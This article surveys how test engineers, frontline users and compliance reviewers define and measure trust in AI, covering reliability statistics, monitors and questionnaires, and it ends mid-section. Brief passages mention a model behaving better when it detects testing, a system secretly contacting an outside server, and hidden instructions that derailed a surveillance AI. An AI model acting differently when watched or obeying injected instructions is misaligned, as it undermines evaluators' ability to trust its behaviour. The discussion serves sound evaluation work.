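# How evaluators, users and compliance staff measure trust in AI

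## What do evaluators, users and compliance staff each mean by trust?

Hospitals, banks, airlines and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in work where a wrong output can lose money or kill people. Before a large organisation puts a system to use, at least three groups have a say in whether to trust it. Evaluators, who are test engineers or independent testers, run the system and record how it behaves. Frontline users, such as radiologists, pilots and soldiers, decide case by case whether to act on its output. Compliance reviewers, who are lawyers, auditors, policy officials and risk officers, check it against laws, standards and internal rules. All three groups say they want AI they can trust, but they often mean different things by trust.

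### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. This wording follows a definition by the researchers Lee and See, which *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) also adopts. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify trusting a system for a stated use. Assurance is the justified confidence of whoever authorises the system, based on a body of evidence, that it is trustworthy enough for that use.

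A lift in a block of flats can have trust, trustworthiness or assurance without the other two. Suppose the cable is badly worn and no inspector has looked at it for years, but the residents use the lift every day without worrying. It has only their trust. Now suppose the cable and brakes are in perfect order, but the inspection is long overdue and the lift shudders so much that everybody takes the stairs. It is trustworthy, but it has neither assurance nor the residents' trust. Finally, suppose the lift shudders and the residents avoid it, but an inspector runs every test in the manual, finds nothing wrong and signs the certificate. Meanwhile, a flaw that no standard test can detect is spreading inside the cable. The lift has assurance because the inspector has good grounds for confidence, but it is neither trustworthy nor trusted by the residents.

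*From resistance to reliance* (2026), an analysis of radiologists' trust in AI, describes how a radiologist may personally trust a tool but not use it until the hospital has formally validated it.

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, worked these distinctions out for the US Defense Department, in a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research corporation. Tate defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

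1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
3. The people who are supposed to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

The condition about people is unusual because it makes human behaviour part of the system's trustworthiness. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. People are very bad at monitoring a task they take no part in, so the car fails the definition however good its software is. Tate also points to older programs for reading medical images. These helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they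 are in an experiment. If Tate's definition is right, an evaluator cannot establish that a system is trustworthy by testing only the machine.

Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The level of assurance depends on whose confidence matters, how much confidence the risks and benefits require, and how much the evidence supports. The same test results might be enough to allow a vehicle onto a test range but far from enough to allow its general use. Tate compares machine learning today with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

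Tate concludes that developers cannot "build in" trust. Different audiences need different arguments. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may well have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

### What each group has to decide

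An evaluator decides whether the evidence shows that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. Passing a bad system exposes other people to its failures in the field, while failing a good one wastes months of work and keeps a useful tool from those who need it. An engineering consultant interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) described a near miss of the first kind. Engineers had extended the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle without repeating the earlier test cycle. During a controlled test, the vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch.

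Frontline users repeatedly make a smaller decision, whether to act on a given output. Following bad advice can injure a patient or kill a soldier, and ignoring good advice wastes the benefit of the system. A development lead in airline crew planning described this difficulty to Bosch and colleagues as the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which a user knows that most outputs are right but not which ones are wrong. Users also carry personal responsibility. In *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026), a radiologist said that nobody would answer for the software's failures, and that it was better to risk one's own mistaken opinion than to delegate responsibility to a program.

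Compliance reviewers decide whether the organisation may use the system at all. If they approve one that breaks the law, the organisation faces fines and lawsuits, and people who never chose to deal with the system may be harmed. Refusing a good system also causes a loss, but that loss is hard to see, so refusal is probably the safer error for the reviewer.

Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, group developers, buyers, assessors and regulators together as "controllers", since all of them apply formal criteria of trustworthiness. They warn that these criteria may not match the ones users apply. For instance, a statistical test of fairness does not always agree with what ordinary people call fair. They also note that controllers can have quite different agendas from one another, which is a good reason to treat test engineers and compliance staff separately.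 A further group, the "subjects", are people such as patients and loan applicants who are affected by an AI system without using it, and who rarely get to test, operate or approve one.

### Rival definitions, or one definition and different evidence?

Plummer (2025) writes in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that evaluators, users and compliance staff in the US Defense Department hold three competing definitions of trustworthy AI, and that the choice among them will influence how the department spends its money.

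Plummer expects trust to mean technical assurance if computer scientists and programme managers define it. The department would then invest in laboratory testing, in verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and serves its intended use), and in resistance to data poisoning, where an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from. Plummer sees a risk that the system would be secure but brittle, or that the department would invest heavily in one that never fully reaches the field.

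If operators defined trust, it would mean that soldiers find the system reliable and easy enough to adopt. Spending would shift to interfaces, repeated field trials and performance where communications are poor. Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would put legal accountability first, and pay for explainable outputs, a human in the loop and technical compatibility with allies. Plummer complains that this last definition does more to ensure that somebody can take the blame than to help win a war.

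Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, argues for the operators' definition as a senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington. The article reports no survey of engineers, operators or lawyers and examines no particular AI programme. It describes a typical failure for the engineers' definition and for the lawyers', but none for the operators', even though soldiers could eagerly adopt a tool that is often wrong.

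Tate would describe the same disagreement as one about evidence. For Tate, a commander needs assurance, while an operator needs to rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. These needs call for different evidence, but all of it concerns the system's trustworthiness. For Plummer, the groups want different things. The difference matters because well-chosen tests could in principle satisfy every group if Tate is right, but if Plummer is right, evidence that satisfies one group may be no use to another.

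In *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues at George Washington University give a reason to expect the disagreement to last. They call trust a "boundary object", a term Star and Griesemer introduced in 1989 for something that several communities share but interpret differently, with enough common structure that they can work together without agreeing on what it is. For example, a nurse reads a patient's chart for doses and an insurer reads it for billable procedures, and they never need to agree on what the chart is for.

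*The epistemologies of trust*, a paper that grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at one university, distinguishes four worldviews on trust. The technocratic view treats trust as a matter of metrology, the science of measurement. The relational view concerns agency and the social contract. A note from the university's Elliott School, also titled *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), describes this kind of trust as a dynamic between user and application, not a simple property of a machine. The critical view sets trust against power. The pragmatic view treats trust as "pedestrian verification", roughly, ordinary checking. Because the paper came from a discussion at one university, it describes these views without counting who holds them.

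The four views also don't correspond neatly to occupations. Evaluators and many compliance staff both sound like technocrats. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes and criticises a regulatory outlook in which trust is a property people can engineer, measure and certify. For example, an explanation of a model's output may satisfy a regulation but mean nothing to the person it concerns.

Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" for machines. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between relying on something, which risks disappointment, and trusting someone, which risks betrayal. An AI system has no will, so it cannot betray anybody. On this view, people should call the system reliable or unreliable and keep "trust" for the designers and companies who can answer for it. This is fair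 as an account of moral trust, but the attitude that Lee and See define does not require moral commitment from the machine, and people plainly have that attitude towards software.

### What people in different roles told interviewers

Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners who develop or manage AI systems and seven people who had been the subject of AI-assisted decisions, most of them job applicants. Both groups tied trust to positive expectations and to risk, but they differed on transparency. Several practitioners thought it important to explain how the development team had worked, for example how it had prepared its data, but none of the decision subjects mentioned this in connection with trust. One decision subject also doubted that explanations of single recommendations helped much, because anyone with time to go through them would have made the decision without AI.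 The researchers recruited partly through colleagues and friends, and they interviewed no one as a frontline user or regulator.

In medicine, technical and clinical staff seem to mean different things by trust. Cano Abadía and Goisauf interviewed thirteen developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and found that the knowledge people thought necessary for trust varied with their role. They also cite an earlier study of cancer imaging in which technical staff most valued traceability and transparency, while clinicians most valued explainability.

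Bosch and colleagues' findings are closer to Tate's account. They interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields from telecoms and defence to banking, who agreed closely that people can call a system "trustworthy" if it performs its intended job every time and takes no other actions. (A defence architect gave the example of a system that secretly contacts an outside server.) The interviewees disagreed about how to establish this. Some watched outcomes in daily use. Others relied on staged engineering tests, like the consultant who broke a customer's wish for one-button operation into some 250 parts and worked through them one by one. A third approach is to accept variable outputs within a margin of error, and a fourth is to assume that the model is untrustworthy and build containment around it.

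That is evidence against Plummer's claim of rival definitions, but it is weaker than it looks. Every interviewee held a senior technical or strategic post, and the list of participants includes no lawyer or auditor, so the interviews may show only that engineers agree with each other.

The groups may also rarely find out that they disagree. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen industry professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten raised the problem of departments working in silos, and ten spoke of having to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Compliance teams often had little connection with day-to-day operations. None of these studies asked evaluators, users and compliance reviewers the same questions about the same system, which would be necessary to settle the matter between Tate and Plummer.

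### From a word to a decision

Whatever people mean by trust, they cannot act on it until they operationalize it, or turn it into something they can observe. This takes a construct, a measure, a threshold and a decision. The construct is the quality someone cares about, and the measure is an observation that stands in for it. The threshold is the level at which the answer changes from no to yes, and the decision is what someone then does. A measure together with its threshold is an acceptance criterion.

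For a hospital considering a tool that finds tumours on scans, the construct is the ability to detect cancer. The measure might be the share of known cancers that the tool flags in a set of old scans, with a threshold of 90 per cent, and the decision is whether to begin a trial with patients. Each step can leave out something that matters. The old scans may come from different machines or different patients than the hospital's own. A tool could reach 90 per cent by flagging nearly everything. The share also doesn't show whether radiologists will heed the flags, which Tate's third condition requires. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues add that the choice of metric and threshold is never neutral, because improving one measure can worsen another, as when a gain in robustness reduces accuracy.

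Each group tends to have trouble with a different step in measuring trust. A software architect for driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that the target was 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous running. That target is clear, but the architect said the field has no tools or methods for making an assurance argument about such systems. Plummer's operators have the opposite problem. He proposes asking whether a system lightens the user's mental load and whether it fails gracefully, which are sensible questions, but he attaches no number to either. Compliance reviewers can find little about trustworthiness by name in the European Union's AI Act. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues found the term in only two articles, the statement of purpose and the one on voluntary codes of conduct, so reviewers must work from more specific duties.

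| Group | Construct | Typical measure | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The system does its intended job and nothing undesirable | Accuracy, failure rate and resistance to attack in tests | A figure fixed in advance, such as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | Pass the system to the next stage or send it back |
| Frontline users | The system will help with the case at hand | Answers to questionnaires; how often users follow or override the output | Usually unwritten; depends on the user's experience and the stakes | Act on this output or not |
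| Compliance reviewers | The system meets legal and internal rules, and someone answers for it | Documents, audits and test reports | Evidence for each applicable requirement | Approve, approve with conditions or refuse |

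## How do test engineers turn trust into numbers?

Test engineers mostly measure trustworthiness rather than trust. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes trust as personal, varying with someone's experience, education, training and personality, and as something military leaders have to manage. Testers can measure trustworthiness more objectively. A trustworthy system must first perform effectively. It should also be safe, secure, reliable, available and maintainable. People should be able to understand it and take control of it, and it should report problems it cannot handle.

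Some of these qualities are easier to count than others. A tester can count crashes, but whether people understand a system depends on their role, since a mechanic and a mission commander need to know different things. The office therefore asks testers to check the interface for each kind of person who works with the system, so the tests take account of some of the personal side of trust.

Testers don't all use the same definition either. In slides for the same office in the same month, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) used one from a government glossary. It covers how well an information system protects privacy and preserves the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data, so a drone that flies into a hillside could still meet it.

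### From an intended use to a pass mark

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. The evaluator first writes down the intended use and the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. The robot will use corridors and lifts, by day and night, among trolleys, wet floors and running children, but it will not cross the car park. The test results will apply only within these limits.

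The limits matter a lot in practice. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. Users also change the limits after testing. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that engineers designed for fixed targets such as buildings and crews later learned to use against moving vehicles.

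The next step is to set the requirements. The Pentagon's testers complain that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or impossible to test. "The robot shall move safely" is one such requirement. A testable version is "The robot shall come within half a metre of a person while moving faster than walking pace on fewer than 1 trip in 100", because two engineers watching the same trip would agree on whether it failed. This version also supplies the measure (the share of trips with a close approach) and the threshold (1 in 100).

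Thresholds usually come from outside the laboratory. An engineer might use the human accident rate or an industry's customary figure as a benchmark, but neither determines how much risk is acceptable. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a dilemma for regulators. If they allow imperfect driverless cars on the road early, the cars may improve faster and save more lives overall, but one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

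The evaluator then has to choose the scenarios. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy action can combine into billions or trillions of situations for a military system. Testers can run only a tiny fraction of them. Repeating one scenario a thousand times shows little beyond how much the system varies in that scenario, so testers use the term coverage for how much of the range of operating conditions their tests represent.

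Testers can pick cases from that range in two sensible but competing ways. Looking for the hardest cases finds more faults per day of work, but the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to how often the system will fail in ordinary use. Testers can estimate that rate by drawing cases at random, in the proportions in which users will meet them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) attaches probabilities to the operating conditions, and notes that the test cases a team already has often don't follow that distribution.

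### How many clean runs are enough?

Say the robot makes its test trips without a single failure. How many trips does the evaluator need before that record means anything?

Let *p* be the failure rate that the hospital wants to rule out. If the robot really fails at that rate, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of completing one trip without failure, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* independent trips. This number shrinks as *n* grows, so luck becomes a worse and worse explanation for a clean record. The evaluator chooses a confidence level *C* and asks for enough trips that a robot failing at rate *p* would have a probability of at most 1 − *C* of getting through them all:

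(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of trips:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, the robot needs 299 trips without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.1. For 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995. Engineers often use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which says that after *n* runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

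| Failure rate to rule out | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 69 clean runs | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 69 million clean hours | 300 million | 461 million |

The evaluator's report should therefore give a bound and its confidence level, such as "fewer than 1 trip in 100 fails, with 95 per cent confidence, under these operating conditions". The 95 per cent means that a robot that fails on 1 trip in 100 would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that this robot has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the bound, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

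A system can meet the requirement and still fail a test like this. A robot that fails on 1 trip in 200, half the rate the hospital allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trips without a failure. Even one that fails on 1 in 1,000 has a 26 per cent chance of failing the test. The evaluator can reduce this risk by deciding in advance to allow one failure, but the test then needs 473 trips. Estimating the failure rate takes still more runs than showing that it is below a limit. An engineer who expects a rate of 1 in 2,000, and wants to estimate it to within 1 in 2,000 either way, needs about 7,700 random cases, according to the approximation in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*.

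The arithmetic also works only if the trips are independent and resemble real use, somebody notices every failure, and the robot stays the same. Once engineers repair a fault, they have a different robot and, strictly speaking, have to restart the count at zero.

### When failures must be extremely rare

Engineers count failures per hour for systems that run continuously. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its probability of running for *T* hours without failure is e^(−λ*T*). By the same reasoning as before, showing with confidence *C* that the failure rate is no higher than λ takes *T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ failure-free hours. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a driver-assistance architect whose target was 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Showing that a system meets this target with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 million failure-free hours. One car running day and night would need 34,000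 years, and a thousand cars would need 34 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about software for aircraft and other life-critical machines in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the software met a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

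Engineers can also fix the bugs they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. Removing bugs from one program cut its failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent, but each remaining bug appeared less often than the one before. On the projected trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

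They did find an exception: if a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could reach the same target in about 16 months. This might apply to AI that reads documents or scans, but somebody still has to know the right answer for every test, and finding it often takes much longer than running the test.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock also mention that the car industry sometimes accepts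 50 per cent confidence for components. Using that level would not change how safe the cars are, but it would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe through test driving before releasing them. Ten years later, Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had passed 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. That is strong evidence about serious crashes, but the evidence about deaths alone is weaker. Even 220 million miles without a death would give only about 91 per cent confidence that the cars met Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. The total also combines miles from five cities and, presumably, many versions of the software.

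This problem is worse with smaller samples. Waymo drove 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, enough to show statistically significant reductions in injury crashes (Waymo, 2026). Typical human drivers would average about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 30 per cent chance of having none. Evaluators can often measure the rate of minor failures but then have to argue on other grounds that major failures follow the same pattern.

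### What engineers use when they cannot run enough tests

Simulation is the usual way to get more runs. A computer can take the hospital robot through a million virtual corridors overnight, and the Department of Defense speaks of examining trillions of scenarios faster than real time. But tests can cover that many situations only by simplifying each one, and the most realistic tests are slow and expensive. The department recommends alternating between the two. Engineers first run huge batches of simulations to find where the system starts to perform poorly, then repeat those cases with real equipment. If the results disagree, they look for the flaw in the simulation and run it again. This method assumes that the simulation includes whatever will cause trouble in the real world. If nobody modeled the glare from a freshly polished floor, the simulation won't reveal that it blinds the robot's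 camera.

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. Engineers write a mathematical model of the design and prove that it has some property, such as never unlocking the medicine drawer while moving, for every input in a stated range. The proof covers only the model, so engineers must assume that the model matches the machine and that they have specified the right property. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation*, another NASA paper, that such proofs are feasible only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

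Few designers of machine-learning systems have been able to do that. A neural network learns to recognise a stop sign from patterns in its training data, and engineers may be unable to tell which patterns it uses. In the Department of Defense's example, a vehicle might brake whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Such a vehicle could pass every test with real stop signs and then halt in front of a red barn. Because parts like these are black boxes, testers have no physical theory for predicting what will happen between two test points, and the department concludes that they must test the whole system much more extensively. The property to prove is also hard to state precisely. Engineers can define "drawer locked" exactly, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

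A runtime monitor avoids some of these problems. It is a separate, usually simpler, device that checks the system while it runs and blocks unsafe actions. The hospital could fit its robot with a laser scanner that cuts the motor whenever something comes too close, even if the neural network has badly misjudged the scene. The department accepts weaker evidence about the AI itself when the system has a validated monitor.

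Suppose the robot makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous error in 10,000. If their failures are independent, together they would let through one error in 100 million hours, the 10⁻⁸ target, and engineers could check each figure with about 30,000 clean trials. But the failures may not be independent, since glare that blinds the camera might also confuse the scanner. Butler and Finelli examined the independence assumption for separately written versions of the same software and found no way to justify it, because confirming it at such low failure rates would again require impossible amounts of testing. A monitor also needs a safe fallback, such as stopping a robot in a corridor, and an aircraft in flight can't stop.

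Process evidence concerns how people built the system. Pomales and Charnetzki propose a trustworthiness metric made up of checklists. These cover whether the developers involved end users in writing the requirements, defined the model's safe operating limits, and planned how to detect when it needs retraining. The answers shape the tests. If the developers have set limits for the hardware, testers check it up to those limits; otherwise, they test it until it breaks. This seems a reasonable way to plan tests, but the checklists measure trustworthiness only if good development habits produce good systems. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to pilot the method.

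Engineers usually combine these kinds of evidence, often in a written argument called an assurance case. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, thinks Kalra and Paddock's numbers should be read the same way, because nobody puts a car on the road knowing only how many miles it has driven. Its developers' many precautions justify some confidence beforehand, and the miles add to it. The same contributor warns that engineers still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence, and that even the best-case calculation assumes that nothing changes between testing and use.

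### When the uses have no edge

Although the hospital can list its corridors, nobody can list everything people will ask of a general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The evaluator therefore has no complete set of operating conditions to sample from.

One response is to evaluate the model for one job at a time. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories, rates how well a system's performance on a target task is known. At the lowest of four levels, performance is unknown. The second level requires measurements on a similar task. The third requires systematic measurement on the task itself, with at least one estimate of uncertainty, and the fourth also covers how well people do their work with the system. A high rating means that the performance is well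 known, not that it is good. A model that scores very well on a public examination may still be at the second level for summarising a hospital's patient notes.

Another response is to test for one kind of harm at a time. In red-team evaluations, testers send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and count how often they succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-failure arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test prompts. If a model answers all 520 prompts in one of them, AdvBench, harmlessly, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. A service that received a million such prompts could still give 5,700 harmful answers. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of a perfect score on AdvBench. Seven of the eight sets are large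 enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, but none can rule out 1 in 1,000.

Even these figures overstate the tests' strength, because the prompts are not independent. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction would reduce them to the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed for the 1-in-100 claim.

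The prompts are not typical of real use either. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This may not be a defect, because the test writers were trying to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how well they did. Unless there is reason to think the test prompts represent real ones, a perfect score puts no limit on the harm rate in use. Kaur also assumed the harm rates in these calculations instead of measuring them, so the audit shows what the tests could establish, not how safe any model is.

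Skilled attackers can provide better evidence than a longer list of prompts. If a red team breaks nine out of ten unsafe models but only one out of ten acceptable ones, its failure to break a new model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much when the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. A team that breaks nine out of ten models whether or not they are safe would provide no evidence by failing. Laboratories therefore need to try their attacks on a model they know is unsafe, but almost none report the result. The method also stops working if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

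Everything so far concerns harms that somebody thought to look for. A coding agent might leak a password or delete a database, and its developers can guard against either once they have seen it. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask how likely the next session is to produce a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

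Test engineers start by estimating the chance that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure. The problem resembles an old one about counting species, in which a naturalist who has stopped finding new animals has probably seen most of the species present. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type, which is the share of observations so far that belong to a type seen exactly once. If 1,000 test sessions have turned up 12 kinds of failure that occurred once each, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 1.2 per cent.

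Developers look at the results as they test and decide whether to continue, instead of fixing the number of sessions in advance. This gives them many chances to stop when the result happens to look good. Li and colleagues constructed an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On real coding-agent sessions, their bound was tighter than a standard bound corrected for repeated checking, and tighter even than the uncorrected one.

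In its basic form, the method requires test sessions that are a random sample of future use. Li and colleagues extend it to cases where the two differ, but the developer has to know how they differ, and the developer of a newly released general-purpose model doesn't. Someone also has to decide when a failure counts as new. The bound covers how often new failures occur, not how severe they are, so a 1 per cent chance of an unfamiliar formatting error and a 1 per cent chance of an unfamiliar way to wipe a server count the same.

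### Four ways to establish the same thing

Engineers who want the same qualities in a system can disagree about what would demonstrate them, as the practitioners interviewed by Bosch and colleagues did. Bosch and colleagues sorted the practitioners' methods into four approaches, and several organisations used more than one.

In the operational approach, people trust a system because its results have been good. A development lead in airline crew planning pointed out that about 10,000 crew members look at each plan and wonder why they didn't get the shifts they wanted, so complaints arrive quickly. The weakness of this approach is that evidence of a failure can take time to appear. When the software repairs a schedule during a disruption, planners know within seconds whether it worked, but a bad monthly plan takes weeks to show. Feedback comes too late if failures go unnoticed or the first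 one is a catastrophe.

Before release, test engineers break the system into parts, analyse the risks and require each stage to pass a test before the next begins. The weakness of this approach is that its methods for AI are unfinished. The driver-assistance architect thought they lagged two to four steps behind the products, and planned to collect evidence over the next four or five software releases because no single release could supply enough.

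Practitioners who take the statistical approach accept that outputs vary and check whether they stay within a margin of error. One defence architect did not mind if an agent tried a hundred times, as long as it reached a good answer fast enough. The statistical approach comes closest to the arithmetic of clean runs, but somebody has to set the margin, which the architect's customers, defence procurement organisations, struggled to do. The approach also requires constant monitoring. In an internal test, hidden instructions made the architect's surveillance system talk about puppies instead of ships, and the only remedy was a full reset that erased everything the system had learned.

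The containment approach starts from distrust of the model. A national government's digital team keeps raw personal data away from its language model, and a telecoms architect wants one AI to produce outputs and a separate one to check them, much as programmers shouldn't write the only tests of their own code. Bosch and colleagues name cost as the weakness, since containment requires duplicate models and extra infrastructure. Butler and Finelli's objection seems at least as serious. Two language models trained on much of the same text may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little protection.

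Bosch and colleagues propose an "alignment hypothesis" instead of ranking the four approaches. Under this hypothesis, trustworthiness depends on whether the authority an organisation gives its AI matches its safeguards, which are testing, data controls, containment and human oversight. Which safeguard matters most depends on the approach. An organisation that gives its AI too much authority for its safeguards faces "pathological risk". The government digital team came close to this, with 94 per cent of its staff using generative AI while the rules were still being developed. An organisation with more safeguards than its AI needs faces "unnecessary friction". A bank that required human approval for every AI system, and let the AI only assist, accepted some of this friction to lower its risk.

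The hypothesis is plausible, and Bosch and colleagues offer it for others to test, but it will be difficult to test in its present form. They rate authority and each safeguard on separate five-level scales, but do not say which level of testing matches which level of authority, so after an accident almost anyone could conclude that the two had been mismatched. Many of the upper levels also describe what interviewees hoped for rather than what any organisation had achieved.

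Nearly all the participants were technical staff, so the four approaches show how much engineers disagree among themselves. Fairness and bias did not come up as main concerns in any domain, including banking and insurance, where a compliance reviewer would probably have raised them early.

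## What do questionnaires about trust measure?

A user's trust in AI is an attitude, so researchers usually have to ask about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for defence testers, mentions more than 60 trust surveys, which vary widely in quality.

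### How researchers build and check a scale

A trust scale is a set of statements, called items, that people rate, usually from 1 to 7. "The system is reliable" is a typical item. Researchers base the items on earlier studies, experts' advice or interviews, and use several because people can misread any one of them. The score is usually the mean of the ratings.

Researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that would explain why people answer some items alike. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) did this in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, using 503 questionnaires from six US Army experiments. Ratings of a system as "dependable" and "reliable" had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between "deceptive" and "underhanded" was 0.76, but the correlation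 between "reliable" and "deceptive", with the scoring of "deceptive" reversed, was only 0.48. The analysis therefore put the two pairs under different factors.

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example across its items or when the same person answers it twice. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast is reliable but not valid. Researchers check validity by testing whether scores rise and fall with measures of related things (convergent validity), differ from measures of other things (divergent validity), and predict or respond to something outside the questionnaire, such as a system's mistakes (criterion validity).

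### Three widely cited scales

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular trust scale in 2000. They collected words that people associated with trust and distrust, asked others to rate how closely each word was related to the two ideas, and grouped the words to produce 12 items. Five items express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system".

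The scale became popular before most of the checking was done. According to Wright and colleagues, Jian and colleagues did not test its convergent or divergent validity. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review from George Mason University, scores the scale at 46 per cent against its guidelines, partly because the original paper does not define trust. Many researchers also reword the items, for instance replacing "system" with "AI". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated scale.

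Schaefer's 2016 Trust Perception Scale measures people's trust in robots. It has 40 items, with a 14-item short version. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way. Schaefer had experts select the items, then validated the scale in two experiments. Razin and Alexander recommend it to testers who want either a single trust score or a breakdown into several factors.

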